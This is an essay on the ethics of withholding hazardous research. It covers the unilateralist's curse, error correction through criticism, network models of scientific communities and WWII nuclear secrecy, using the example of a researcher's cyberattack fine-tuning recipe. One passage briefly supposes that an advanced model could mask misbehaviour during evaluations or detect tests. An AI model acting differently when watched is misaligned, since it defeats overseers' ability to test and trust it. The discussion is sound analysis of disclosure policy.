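Even researchers in computer security withhold a good deal. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) evaluates how well AI systems write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Its team reported the real flaws privately and published anonymised results, but withheld the targets, the exploit instructions and the full records of what the AI systems did. They also withheld the patches, since a patch can show an attacker where the flaw was. They acknowledge that this makes the study harder for other researchers to rerun.

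Whether defenders respond to a published attack depends partly on what researchers get rewarded for. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field directs less attention to defence than to attack. If that is right, people who publish attacks in the hope that others will work on defences may be too optimistic. The paper finds it plausible that in some subfields attack research deserves more attention while the main threats are still poorly understood. The researcher's recipe might belong to one of these subfields, since the company did not know it had a problem. Forty more recipes for the same model would be harder to justify on those grounds.

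AI may also be changing who can use a published finding. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A model that can explain a difficult paper to a novice extends the Goldilocks zone to less skilled people. A model that can do research would make independent discovery more likely, which weakens the case for secrecy. Both effects could be large, and they have opposite implications for secrecy, so an estimate that was reasonable in 2020 may be badly wrong now.

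### The unilateralist's curse

Several people may have made the same dangerous discovery, and any one of them can publish it whatever the rest decide. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

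Suppose five people each have the recipe, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%. If each acts on their own judgment, at least one of them publishes in the other 41% of cases. If they decided by majority vote, the recipe would come out only when three or more were wrong, which happens in about 0.9% of cases.

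Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When each person can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of many honest estimates is usually too high. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the value most. In their model, each person's estimate of the value of acting contains a random error. If acting does harm equal to one standard deviation of that error, then in a group of four there is about a 50% chance that somebody will act.

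### When anyone can veto

The researcher might try to avoid the curse by requiring everyone's consent, but this creates the opposite problem. Suppose publication would do good, and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any one of them can block publication, at least one will do so in 41% of cases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applied the point to censorship, arguing that a board of reviewers who can each stop a blog post is as vulnerable to one person's mistake as a group of authors who can each publish it. Davis wrote the post partly because he suspected people were invoking the curse to protect some group's power.

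The error rates for the five people under different rules are as follows:

| Who decides | Harmful paper comes out | Beneficial paper stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| One person chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| The majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority rule makes the fewest mistakes overall, but a veto might be better if a harmful paper would be catastrophic. If harmful and beneficial papers are equally common, the veto does less damage than majority rule when releasing a harmful paper is more than about 47 times as bad as suppressing a beneficial one. If only one paper in ten is harmful, the threshold rises to about 420 times. A recipe for a pandemic virus could easily exceed that threshold. It is much less clear that the cyberattack recipe would, and a paper showing only that the company's claim was too strong would fall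 far below it.

A veto may not prevent publication in practice. One reader of Davis's post observed that when a member of the Security Council vetoes an action, other countries can often go ahead without it. An author can likewise take a rejected paper to another website. Unless the websites coordinate, whether the paper is published depends on the most permissive one.

### The principle of conformity

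Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who want to serve the common good and could each act, or block others from acting, on their own. Under this principle, they should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They could share their evidence and try to agree, adjust their own judgement to allow for the curse, or "comply in action, defy in thought" by going along with the group's decision while still disagreeing with it.

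Adjusting one's own judgement works without communication, at least in theory. The researcher can reason that her choice matters only if none of the other four would publish, which suggests that all four thought publication harmful. Suppose each researcher is right 90% of the time and she initially considered safety and harm equally likely. If she judges publication safe and the other four judge it harmful, the chance that it is safe is about 1 in 730, so she should stay silent.

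*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post on the game theory of the curse, shows where this reasoning breaks down. If the other four reason the same way, they will stay silent whatever they think of the paper, so she can learn nothing from their silence. Instead, each person who thinks the paper is safe should publish it with some probability, which the post's formula puts at about one half for these five people if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A harmful paper would then come out in about 23% of cases, down from 41%, but a beneficial one would stay secret in about 5%. Even perfectly rational people do much worse this way than by voting, and few researchers will decide at random whether to publish.

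Deferring to the group is more practical. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing institutions when these are effective. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content after two studies that some people thought might help others develop bioweapons. Where there is no such institution, the people who could publish can hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each can imagine how the vote would go and act on the result.

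Any vote requires deciding who should take part. A vote among everyone who has the recipe would leave out researchers who avoided this line of work because they thought it too dangerous, so it would favour publication. It would also leave out the public, who would suffer the attacks. Bostrom and colleagues discuss both problems without settling them. If most of the voters were the company's employees, the result would favour secrecy for reasons unrelated to safety. The principle assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, so it gives the researcher no reason to let people with something to hide outvote her.

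### Objections to conformity

Majority rule has an error rate of 0.9% if people make mistakes independently, but alignment researchers often read the same essays and trust the same few colleagues. If three of the five adopt the opinion of one senior researcher, that opinion wins every vote, and the majority errs 10% of the time. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post criticising the principle, gave the example of a population in which 90% take their opinions from the same guru. Anyone who disagrees with the guru then looks like a reckless loner, even if the other 10% reached the same conclusion by many different routes. The reader suggested that people should form their opinions independently and combine them only when they act, which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan. The five should therefore write down their views before they discuss them. For the same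 reason, a large majority in a close-knit community is weaker evidence than it looks.

Consulting colleagues about a secret can also spread it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the disputed act may be sharing information. In the example, if the researcher is the only person with the recipe, the chance of wrongful publication is 10%. If she sends it to four colleagues for advice and they don't agree to abide by a vote, five people can now publish it and the chance rises to 41%. She can reduce this danger by describing the recipe's effects without including it, although her colleagues will then judge it less accurately. Spies might also read the messages. A comment on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* argued that few private arrangements could keep out a determined government, so researchers who share hazards privately may be sharing them only with the most capable and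 dangerous organisations. That matters less for the cyberattack recipe, which a well-funded agency may already have, than for an original idea.

A third objection is that deference can preserve a mistake that everyone shares. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the loss of funding, and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by about the right amount instinctively, in which case conforming deliberately as well would go too far. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may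 remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They also think that modern science, which gives prizes for originality, may have lost much of its old bias against acting alone.

Their last point is plausible for academic science but less so for a company, where an employee who publishes against her colleagues' wishes may lose her job. The strength of the principle depends on where the researcher works and what she wants to reveal. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where the worst outcome is extreme, regulation is weak or the technology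 is new, and he gives future AI as a case of all three. The recipe has at least some of these features, and nobody can take it back once it is public. The news that the company's claim was too strong has hardly any of them, and the company could publish a correction if the news turned out to be wrong.

### Deferring to other people's hazard models

Alignment researchers disagree about how AI could become dangerous, so they also disagree about which ideas are exfohazards. One researcher may think an idea is trivial while another thinks it could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people who hear of a possible exfohazard from another researcher should keep it secret even if they think the danger is imaginary.

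The post argues that somebody's model of AI risk is roughly right, but nobody knows whose. If everyone feels free to share whatever looks harmless under their own model, the dangerous ideas will leak too. If researchers expect such leaks, they will talk only to people who already agree with them. The post concludes that both outcomes are worse than keeping some harmless ideas secret.

Without an exception, a stranger could announce that birds are an exfohazard and oblige everyone never to mention them. The post therefore lets people talk about anything they already knew or later discovered for themselves, so hearing a secret never makes someone more likely to spread it.

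One reader objected that the policy would still let anyone block anything. If Alice told him about her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, considered it dangerous, the reader would have to keep quiet. Under that rule, the policy would be disastrous. If fifty researchers each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless idea for a dangerous one, 99.5% of harmless ideas would draw at least one objection. The post's author replied that the reader had misunderstood, and that only the person who shared an idea could restrict it, so Alice could ask him to keep her research secret but Bob couldn't. The reader accepted this version, though he thought it was covered by the ordinary rule against repeating what someone says in confidence.

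Even this version gives Alice some power over what others say. If she tells a colleague about an idea that he would have found next week, she could silence him for years. Another reader suggested that the duty should last only as long as the colleague would have needed to find the idea himself. This is fair in principle, but nobody can know how long that would have been, and the person who wants to talk will probably guess a short time. The post concedes that a secret may also steer someone's research until he "discovers" it and believes he did so independently.

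The policy also prevents him from publishing an argument that Alice is wrong if the argument would reveal her idea. If she is mistaken, the people who respect her secret can't correct the mistake in public.

The proposal would make it safer for the researcher to ask for advice. If the four colleagues promise in advance not to pass on what she tells them, she can show them the whole recipe without adding four more people who feel free to publish it, though a colleague who already had the same idea could still publish it. The proposal wouldn't settle whether she should publish the recipe, because she found it herself. It also wouldn't restrain anyone else who discovers it, so the curse would remain.

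## The argument that openness corrects errors

If the researcher and her colleagues vote to keep the recipe secret, they may prevent an attack, but they also make it harder for anyone else to discover that she got something wrong. The best-known argument for openness starts from this cost:

1. Researchers make mistakes.
2. They fail to notice some of their own mistakes.
3. Outside critics catch some of the mistakes that researchers miss.
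4. Restriction reduces the number of critics who can examine a finding.
5. So restriction leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The third depends on who the critics are and whether anyone listens to them, and the fourth depends on who loses access. Even if all four are true, the conclusion does not indicate how many more mistakes survive.

### Mill and Popper on being corrected

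Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people hold as many sensible opinions as they do, though most of them judge most things badly, because they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience alone isn't enough, because people have to argue about what it means. He concludes that we should rely on a judgement only while the means of correcting it are at hand. Even our best-supported beliefs, he says, have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

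Mill thinks people have a right to be confident in a claim if opponents have had every chance to refute it and have failed. They have no such right if they stopped opponents from trying because they assumed the claim was true. Before the researcher ran her experiment, the company could say that nobody had shown its safety claim to be wrong, but that would have meant very little if its terms of service had banned such experiments.

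Mill was attacking governments and majorities that silence other people. The researcher silences nobody by keeping her own recipe to herself. The recipe is also a set of instructions rather than an opinion, so a criminal can use it without being persuaded of anything. Mill's argument therefore doesn't oblige her to publish the recipe. It applies better to the conclusions she draws from it. If she announces that the model is dangerous and shows nobody her evidence, she is asking readers to accept her verdict while withholding what Mill calls "the means of judging".

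He also anticipated people who would suppress an opinion because it is harmful, without claiming that it is false. He replied that whether an opinion is harmful is as open to dispute as whether it is true, and needs discussion just as much. This is a problem for anyone who withholds a hazardous finding. The researcher's judgement that the recipe is dangerous might be wrong, and people who haven't seen the recipe are badly placed to say so. If a bug in her test made a useless recipe look effective, secrecy would keep others from finding the bug and challenging her reason for withholding the recipe.

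Criticism can be useful even when a claim is true. Near the end of his chapter, Mill warns that people hold an uncontested truth as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it, and may eventually forget what it means. Suppose the company's claim had been correct for the model as sold. If nobody challenged it, the staff might remember that their models can't carry out long cyberattacks but forget that this was tested only without extra training. They might then repeat the claim about the next model.

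Karl Popper made a similar argument about science. In a passage reproduced in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), on the blog idiolect, he says that objectivity comes from "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", not from individual scientists trying to be objective. A scientist may be convinced that her theory is unassailable, but her competitors will take that as a challenge. On this view, science can tolerate a good deal of vanity and stubbornness as long as rivals have access to the work. A restricted finding loses this protection if only the author's friends see it.

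### What makes criticism effective

Criticism can be public and still achieve nothing. The philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions a scientific community must meet for criticism to improve its work. It needs public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members have to respond to criticism by collecting new data or changing their minds. They need shared standards for judging who is right. And they have to give critics a roughly equal hearing, so that power or status doesn't settle the argument. Longino was especially interested in background assumptions, which people in a group often don't notice because everyone shares them. The company in the example assumed that testing its model as sold was enough, and it took an outsider to show otherwise.

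Restriction directly affects only the first condition, and a private venue may partly substitute for a public one. The other three can also fail when research is public. If the researcher publishes everything and the company ignores her, her criticism has a venue but gets no response. If she sends the recipe to ten testers and the company has promised in advance to answer each objection in writing, she might get more correction from a private process than from a public one. But a company that controls access can usually also choose the critics, pay them and decide whose objections count, which makes an equal hearing less likely. If it ignores a private objection, outsiders don't know the objection was made.

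*Two Millian Arguments* discusses two readings of Mill. Philip Kitcher thinks Mill chiefly wanted to protect people's freedom to pursue their own idea of a good life. Kitcher argues that in some scientific fields, political and epistemological imbalances bias research towards conclusions that threaten this freedom for underprivileged groups, so Mill's own views give grounds for limiting inquiry. In Longino's reading, free criticism overcomes bias by exposing the assumptions behind it. Which of them is right about a given field depends largely on whether its critics share the bias, because more criticism from people who share it won't help much.

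### Why alignment may need more criticism than most fields

Mill thought people correct their mistakes by discussion and by experience. In most of AI, experience corrects many of them. A company that wrongly believes its translation software is excellent will soon learn otherwise from its customers. But alignment researchers often claim that something will not happen, for example that a model won't deceive its developers, and such a claim can look correct until it fails.

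Testing gives weaker support to claims like this than people might expect. Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent tests and the model behaves well in all of them. A model that misbehaves 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, the company would need about three million tests.

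Navaie gives further reasons why experience may come too late. Nobody can ethically test a system until it fails if the failure could be a civilisational catastrophe. An advanced model might also mask its bad behaviour during an evaluation, in which case even three million successful tests would prove little, because they would not be a fair sample of how the model behaves outside testing. Navaie draws on Popper and concludes that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. A test is severe, roughly, if a false claim would probably fail it. The person who made the claim is rarely the best person to devise such a test.

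Researchers who are candid about the weaknesses of their work still need critics, because they can list only the limitations they know about. Of the ten alignment papers that Navaie coded, nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, though the pattern is plausible.

This case for extra criticism doesn't apply to all alignment research. If a paper claims that a training method reduces rude answers by a tenth, anyone who uses the method will find out fairly easily whether it works. Criticism matters most when somebody is about to rely on a claim to make a decision that can't be undone, such as releasing the weights of a powerful model. But publishing a dangerous recipe can't be undone either, so the risk of irreversible harm is a reason for secrecy as well as for openness.

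### How many critics are enough?

The argument concludes that having fewer critics leaves more mistakes uncorrected, but how many more depends partly on how many critics remain. Suppose the researcher's paper contains a serious flaw, and each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of catching it. The flaw survives three reviewers with probability 0.8^3, or 51%, and twenty reviewers with probability 0.8^20, or about 1%. If three and twenty reviewers were the only options, the case for a wide audience would be very strong.

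A small group of reviewers can make up for its size with skill, which is the hope behind most restricted review. Three experts who each catch the flaw half the time will all miss it in only 12.5% of cases, and it would take ten of the weaker reviewers to do better.

But experts who trained together and work on the same problems tend to overlook the same things. Suppose 30% of flaws fall in a blind spot that all three experts share, and they each catch half of the rest. A flaw then survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125, or about 39%. Adding more experts of the same kind can never bring this below 30%, no matter how many the researcher invites. One outsider with a 20% chance of catching any flaw, including those in the blind spot, improves the result more than a fourth expert would:

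| Reviewers | Chance that the flaw survives |
|---|---|
| 3 ordinary reviewers | 51% |
| 20 ordinary reviewers | 1% |
| 3 experts, no shared blind spot | 12.5% |
| 3 experts with a shared blind spot | 39% |
| 4 experts with the same blind spot | 34% |
| 3 experts with the blind spot and 1 outsider | 31% |
| 3 experts with the blind spot and 5 outsiders | 13% |

Mill wrote that people who distrust their own judgement rely on "the world" instead, but that each person's world is only the part they come into contact with, such as their party, church or class. An alignment researcher may similarly mistake agreement within her institute for general agreement.

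Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects to Longino's case for diverse investigators. Freedman argues that objectivity in Longino's sense amounts to people agreeing on standards that depend on their context, and that this gives a political reason for wanting diversity rather than one about knowledge. A simpler reason, which doesn't depend on any theory of objectivity, is that people with different backgrounds overlook different things, so a flaw is less likely to get past all of them.

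Errors can be corrected without showing the paper to the whole public. Each extra reviewer catches less than the one before, because there is less left to catch. With three experts and seventeen outsiders, the flaw would survive in just under 1% of cases, so opening the paper to thousands more readers could improve that by less than one percentage point. But the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each person who receives the recipe has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, a group of eight leaks it in about 8% of cases and a group of twenty in about 18%. The researcher might reasonably accept that risk for a mild hazard but not for a severe one.

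Publication may also bring fewer critics than it seems to. If a thousand people read a paper and three of them check it, it has had three reviewers. Openness brings mistaken objections too. If each of twenty reviewers has a 5% chance of raising one, there is a 64% chance that the author will have to answer at least one, compared with 14% for three reviewers. Mill thought people understand a truth better after defending it, but answering mistaken objections takes time that researchers with a release deadline may not have.

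When the researcher chooses her own reviewers, she can't deliberately invite people who lack her blind spot if she doesn't know what it is. If her five outsiders learned the subject from the same textbook and share the blind spot, the flaw survives in about 33% of cases rather than the 13% she expected. When a paper is public, critics select themselves, and someone she has never heard of may write to say that her control group makes no sense. Such a critic isn't guaranteed to appear, but the chance of one is the main thing that openness adds once a restricted group is reasonably large.

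Reviewers who catch a flaw still have to persuade the author to correct it. If each of twenty reviewers has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, it survives in 1% of cases when the author accepts every valid criticism, but in 12% when the author accepts only half. Other readers can act on a criticism that the author rejects, but only if it was made in public, where they can hear it.

Redaction can preserve much of the benefit. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in the published part or in the withheld recipe, that twenty ordinary reviewers read the published part, and that the three experts with the blind spot see the recipe. The flaw survives in about 20% of cases, roughly half the rate if the experts alone had reviewed the whole paper. Almost all the remaining risk is in the recipe, so the researcher should find more and different testers for it.

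### Mill on chosen critics

Mill considered a similar arrangement. The Catholic Church of his day let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while ordinary believers needed special permission that was hard to get. A defender could say that the public doesn't need to examine every objection as long as somebody competent does.

Mill granted that the Church benefited from letting its clergy read opponents' books. The clergy learned the opposing arguments, and some became clever advocates. But they read the books to refute them, and they had no more choice than the laity about what to believe. A tester is in much the same position if her contract lets her help the company answer criticism but not conclude that the criticism is right. She needs permission to reach conclusions the company doesn't want and to tell someone about them.

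He also thought that objections should come from people who believe them and will argue for them as hard as they can, because a teacher who presents an opponent's case tends to present it weakly. He admired the devil's advocate whom the Church appoints to argue against making someone a saint, and recommended inventing opponents where no real ones exist. Many companies do something similar when they ask employees to attack the company's own models. This is sensible, but an employee assigned to doubt a claim may not look as hard for flaws as a rival who thinks it is false.

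Mill's last argument was practical. He thought it impossible, in the world as it then was, to keep from the uninstructed what the instructed could read, so everything had to be free to publish. That may have been true of printed books with thousands of clerical readers, but it's less obviously true of a file that only six people have. Still, any of the six could leak the file faster than a reader in Mill's time could copy out a book.

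### When less communication makes a group more reliable

A result from the philosophy of science suggests that more access doesn't always mean more correction. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) found that a group of scientists can sometimes be more likely to reach the truth if its members see less of each other's data.

He begins with four medical researchers who have to choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but by bad luck each of them gets a discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

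If all four see both results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody then thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody uses it or gets the evidence that would show they are wrong. The chance that both results are discouraging is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But if the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 0.56. She would have kept using the new treatment and might have discovered that it was better.

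Zollman then ran simulations of larger groups, using a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had developed. It works as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with a random belief about whether the new treatment is better.
2. In each round, they all use whichever treatment they think is better and record the results.
3. They update their beliefs on their own results and those of the people they are connected to.
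4. The simulation ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

He compared a ring, in which each scientist sees only the results of two neighbours, with a wheel, in which one scientist is also connected to everybody, and a complete network, in which everyone sees everything. Over 10,000 runs for each size of group, scientists in the ring found the better treatment most often. Those in the complete network found it least often, but were much faster when they succeeded. In a complete network, a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once and can lead them all to give up on the better treatment. In a ring, such results discourage a few scientists while others keep experimenting.

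Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six scientists and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. A network can settle on the worse treatment only when the new treatment is better. When the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, because scientists who use the new treatment keep getting evidence against it.

### How far Zollman's result goes

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. With ten scientists each treating 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared when it succeeded 52.5% of the time or more.

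Larger groups also benefited less from limited communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, and the complete network found it in 99.12% of runs. The ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete network took 20, a delay few people would accept for such a small gain in accuracy.

Less-connected groups had the largest advantage when there were few scientists, little data in each round and hardly any difference between the treatments. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the advantage reverse in this model, but they point to related models in which better-connected groups do better. In one, scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse. In another, biased participants try to persuade the community of their own view, which is uncomfortably close to AI safety research, where companies assess their own products.

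Alignment research could fall within the narrow range where the effect occurs. Some of its questions interest only a handful of groups, experiments can be expensive, and two training methods may differ only slightly. If everyone drops a promising method after one discouraging paper, the field may lose it for years. But secrecy would then deprive the researchers who most need data, and Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies that let everyone use all the evidence. Some researchers can be stubborn or keep exploring a method that looks unpromising, and the field can insist on more data before it accepts or abandons an idea.

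The model gives even less support to secrecy. Everyone in Zollman's ring shares everything with their neighbours, and he recommends limiting information only if the network stays connected. Complete isolation, like that of a laboratory that shares nothing, would be disastrous for the two pessimists in his four-person example, because they would never try the new treatment and never hear from anyone who had.

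The ring also withholds results regardless of their content, so a scientist across the ring misses good and bad news equally. A company that withholds results usually does so because they are dangerous or embarrassing, so the results it publishes give a biased picture. Mistakes in the model come from bad luck rather than faulty tests, and nobody checks anyone else's method, so the model can't show what happens when critics lose the chance to find a bug. The model does bear on how quickly scientists should be swayed by each other's results. Two alignment teams could get much of the ring's benefit by finishing their experiments before comparing notes and then publishing everything.

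Other models give different results. In *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure*, a community's ability to settle a question depends critically on how far its members follow Merton's norms, including disclosure. But a community can settle on a wrong answer, and Zollman's complete network settles questions fastest. In a later paper, *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), Zollman concludes that more contact can help a group reach both agreement and truth, but doesn't always.

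### Withholding evidence to help people find the truth

Courts and medical trials deliberately withhold information to get more accurate answers. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed judges who keep evidence from a jury, such as hearsay or a defendant's past crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. The jury may reach a more accurate verdict as a result, even when the withheld evidence is relevant and easy to share. Goldman called this epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without asking them, to improve their beliefs.

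Anyone who withholds evidence because it might mislead people has to know a lot to judge its effect. Evidence that misleads on one question may be essential to another, and its effect depends on what else people already know. Suppose a company hides a failed safety test because it expects the public to overreact. An engineer at another company, who has seen the same odd failure in her own model, might have realised that both failures came from a training method the two companies shared. The first company couldn't have foreseen this, because it didn't know what she knew. Whoever withholds evidence will miss more of these connections when the audience is larger and more varied, as it is in science.

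Anyone who claims that better beliefs justify interference must also explain why. Bullock argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that a defender has to say whether better beliefs are valuable because they improve people's lives or valuable as knowledge, and that these two answers form a dilemma.

Medical trials are a clearer example. Patients who take an inert pill often improve, so researchers testing a drug compare it with a placebo and don't tell patients which one they are getting. *Intentional ignorance* (1998), a history of the practice, treats blind assessment as the foundation of modern medical research. *Placebo controls and epistemic control in orthodox medicine* (1993) argues that blinding introduces its own bias, because placebos produce real improvements that medicine can't explain. But few people would conclude that patients should be told which treatment they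 are getting.

AI testers have a similar reason to hide some of their material. If they publish their test questions in advance, a developer can train a model on them, and the model will score well without being any safer. Testers may also need to disguise a test if the model can detect it.

These cases show that full disclosure to everyone at all times isn't always the best way to find the truth, but they don't show that critics should see less. In a blinded trial, patients normally know that they may get a placebo, and the researchers can reveal who got what afterward. In court, the lawyers on both sides usually know about the disputed evidence and argue over whether the jury should hear it, and a higher court can review the judge's decision. Only people whose reactions would spoil the result lose access, and usually only for a time. Testers can handle test questions the same way by releasing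 them once they stop using them.

The researcher withholds her recipe to protect the people whom criminals might attack, not to improve her readers' beliefs. She would happily let her readers know everything if none of them were criminals, and she accepts some loss of criticism in return for that protection. The company that hides its failed test because the public would misunderstand it is making the paternalist's argument. Its position is much weaker than a judge's, because it has a stake in the verdict and nobody is arguing the other side.

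## Scientific findings that were withheld

Nobody has measured how many mistakes secrecy leaves uncorrected, so the reviewer calculation in the previous section used invented error rates. Some evidence comes from cases where scientists withheld a finding, or nearly did, and later events tested both the finding and the fear of publishing it. Three well-documented cases concern nuclear physics in 1940, bird flu in 2011 and 2012, and a botulinum toxin in 2013.

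### Graphite and the atomic bomb

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. To keep this chain reaction going in natural uranium, physicists have to slow the neutrons with a material called a moderator, which must absorb very few of them. In 1940 the main candidates were heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that manufacturers could supply by the ton.

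Nobody knew whether carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, an effective target area, which they measure in millibarns for carbon. The German physicist Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that carbon would work only if its cross section was no more than 7.8 millibarns. The modern value is about 3.2. Impurities make the measurement difficult, and boron is the worst of them because four or five boron atoms absorb as many neutrons as a million carbon atoms.

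Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep such results from Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Spencer Weart, 1976) describes Szilard's first attempt, in the spring of 1939. He and his friends asked laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark to send their papers to journals as usual, so that authors could prove who was first, but to have the printing delayed. Meanwhile, the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but agreed to go along with the majority.

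Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact because its members doubted that everyone would keep to it, and because a mistaken press report had led them to think that the important facts were already leaking out in America. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases. According to Weart, the publication prompted officially supported nuclear research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one dissenting group was enough to defeat the scheme.

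Szilard had more success a year later, when Europe was at war. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured carbon's cross section at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make graphite look promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked Fermi to keep it secret, and the figure stayed out of print. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee released the harmless ones and held back the rest, which went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so the authors would get credit.

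Other physicists on the American project could therefore still check the carbon measurement, and in 1942 a repetition in Chicago gave 4.9 millibarns.

### Bothe's measurement

In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured how far neutrons travelled through a sphere of very pure industrial graphite and calculated a cross section of 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of the graphite and tested the ash for impurities, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. They attributed the other 7.5 to the carbon and concluded that graphite was hardly suitable as a moderator.

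They wrongly assumed that any boron would stay in the ash, when much of it escapes as graphite burns. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found the boron within a few months. But the German army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, calculate that with Hanle's result and a better figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe would have arrived at 5.0 millibarns, almost the same as the American figure.

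The Americans ran into the same puzzle that January. Fermi burned some graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected from a manufacturer's measurement of its boron. Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping, though the manufacturer's physicist disagreed. In both countries, someone other than the experimenter suspected the right explanation, but in America the two were working together.

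Secrecy leaves errors uncorrected, which is the usual complaint about it. Szilard considered this a benefit, because the people making the errors might have been building a bomb for Hitler.

### Did the graphite secret matter?

Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists would have learned that carbon was suitable and that something must be wrong with their sample. Instead they switched from graphite to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist on the German project, also blamed Bothe's experiment, saying in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled it.

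Park and colleagues reject this account. They find that air gaps made no noticeable difference and point out that the army already knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The army ruled out graphite anyway, because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. German graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi's team considered, and Germany was desperately short of coke, which it needed to make both graphite and steel. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. A published cross section would not have given Germany purer graphite or more coke.

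This argument is stronger for 1942 than for 1940. If Fermi had published in the spring of 1940, German physicists would have had the carbon figure about a year before Hanle's discovery. A manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, later claimed that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite that year. But the Americans wanted 250 tons for their first reactor, so this would have met only a small part of the need. Secrecy about the carbon figure probably made little difference to the German project, though it could have made more if Germany had been better supplied.

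Secrecy also kept the figure from British physicists. Weart notes that they regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and that the American result could have put them on a different track. The American physicist Herbert York wrote that when two Soviet scientists published a discovery about uranium in June 1940, the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Russians that there was a big secret project.

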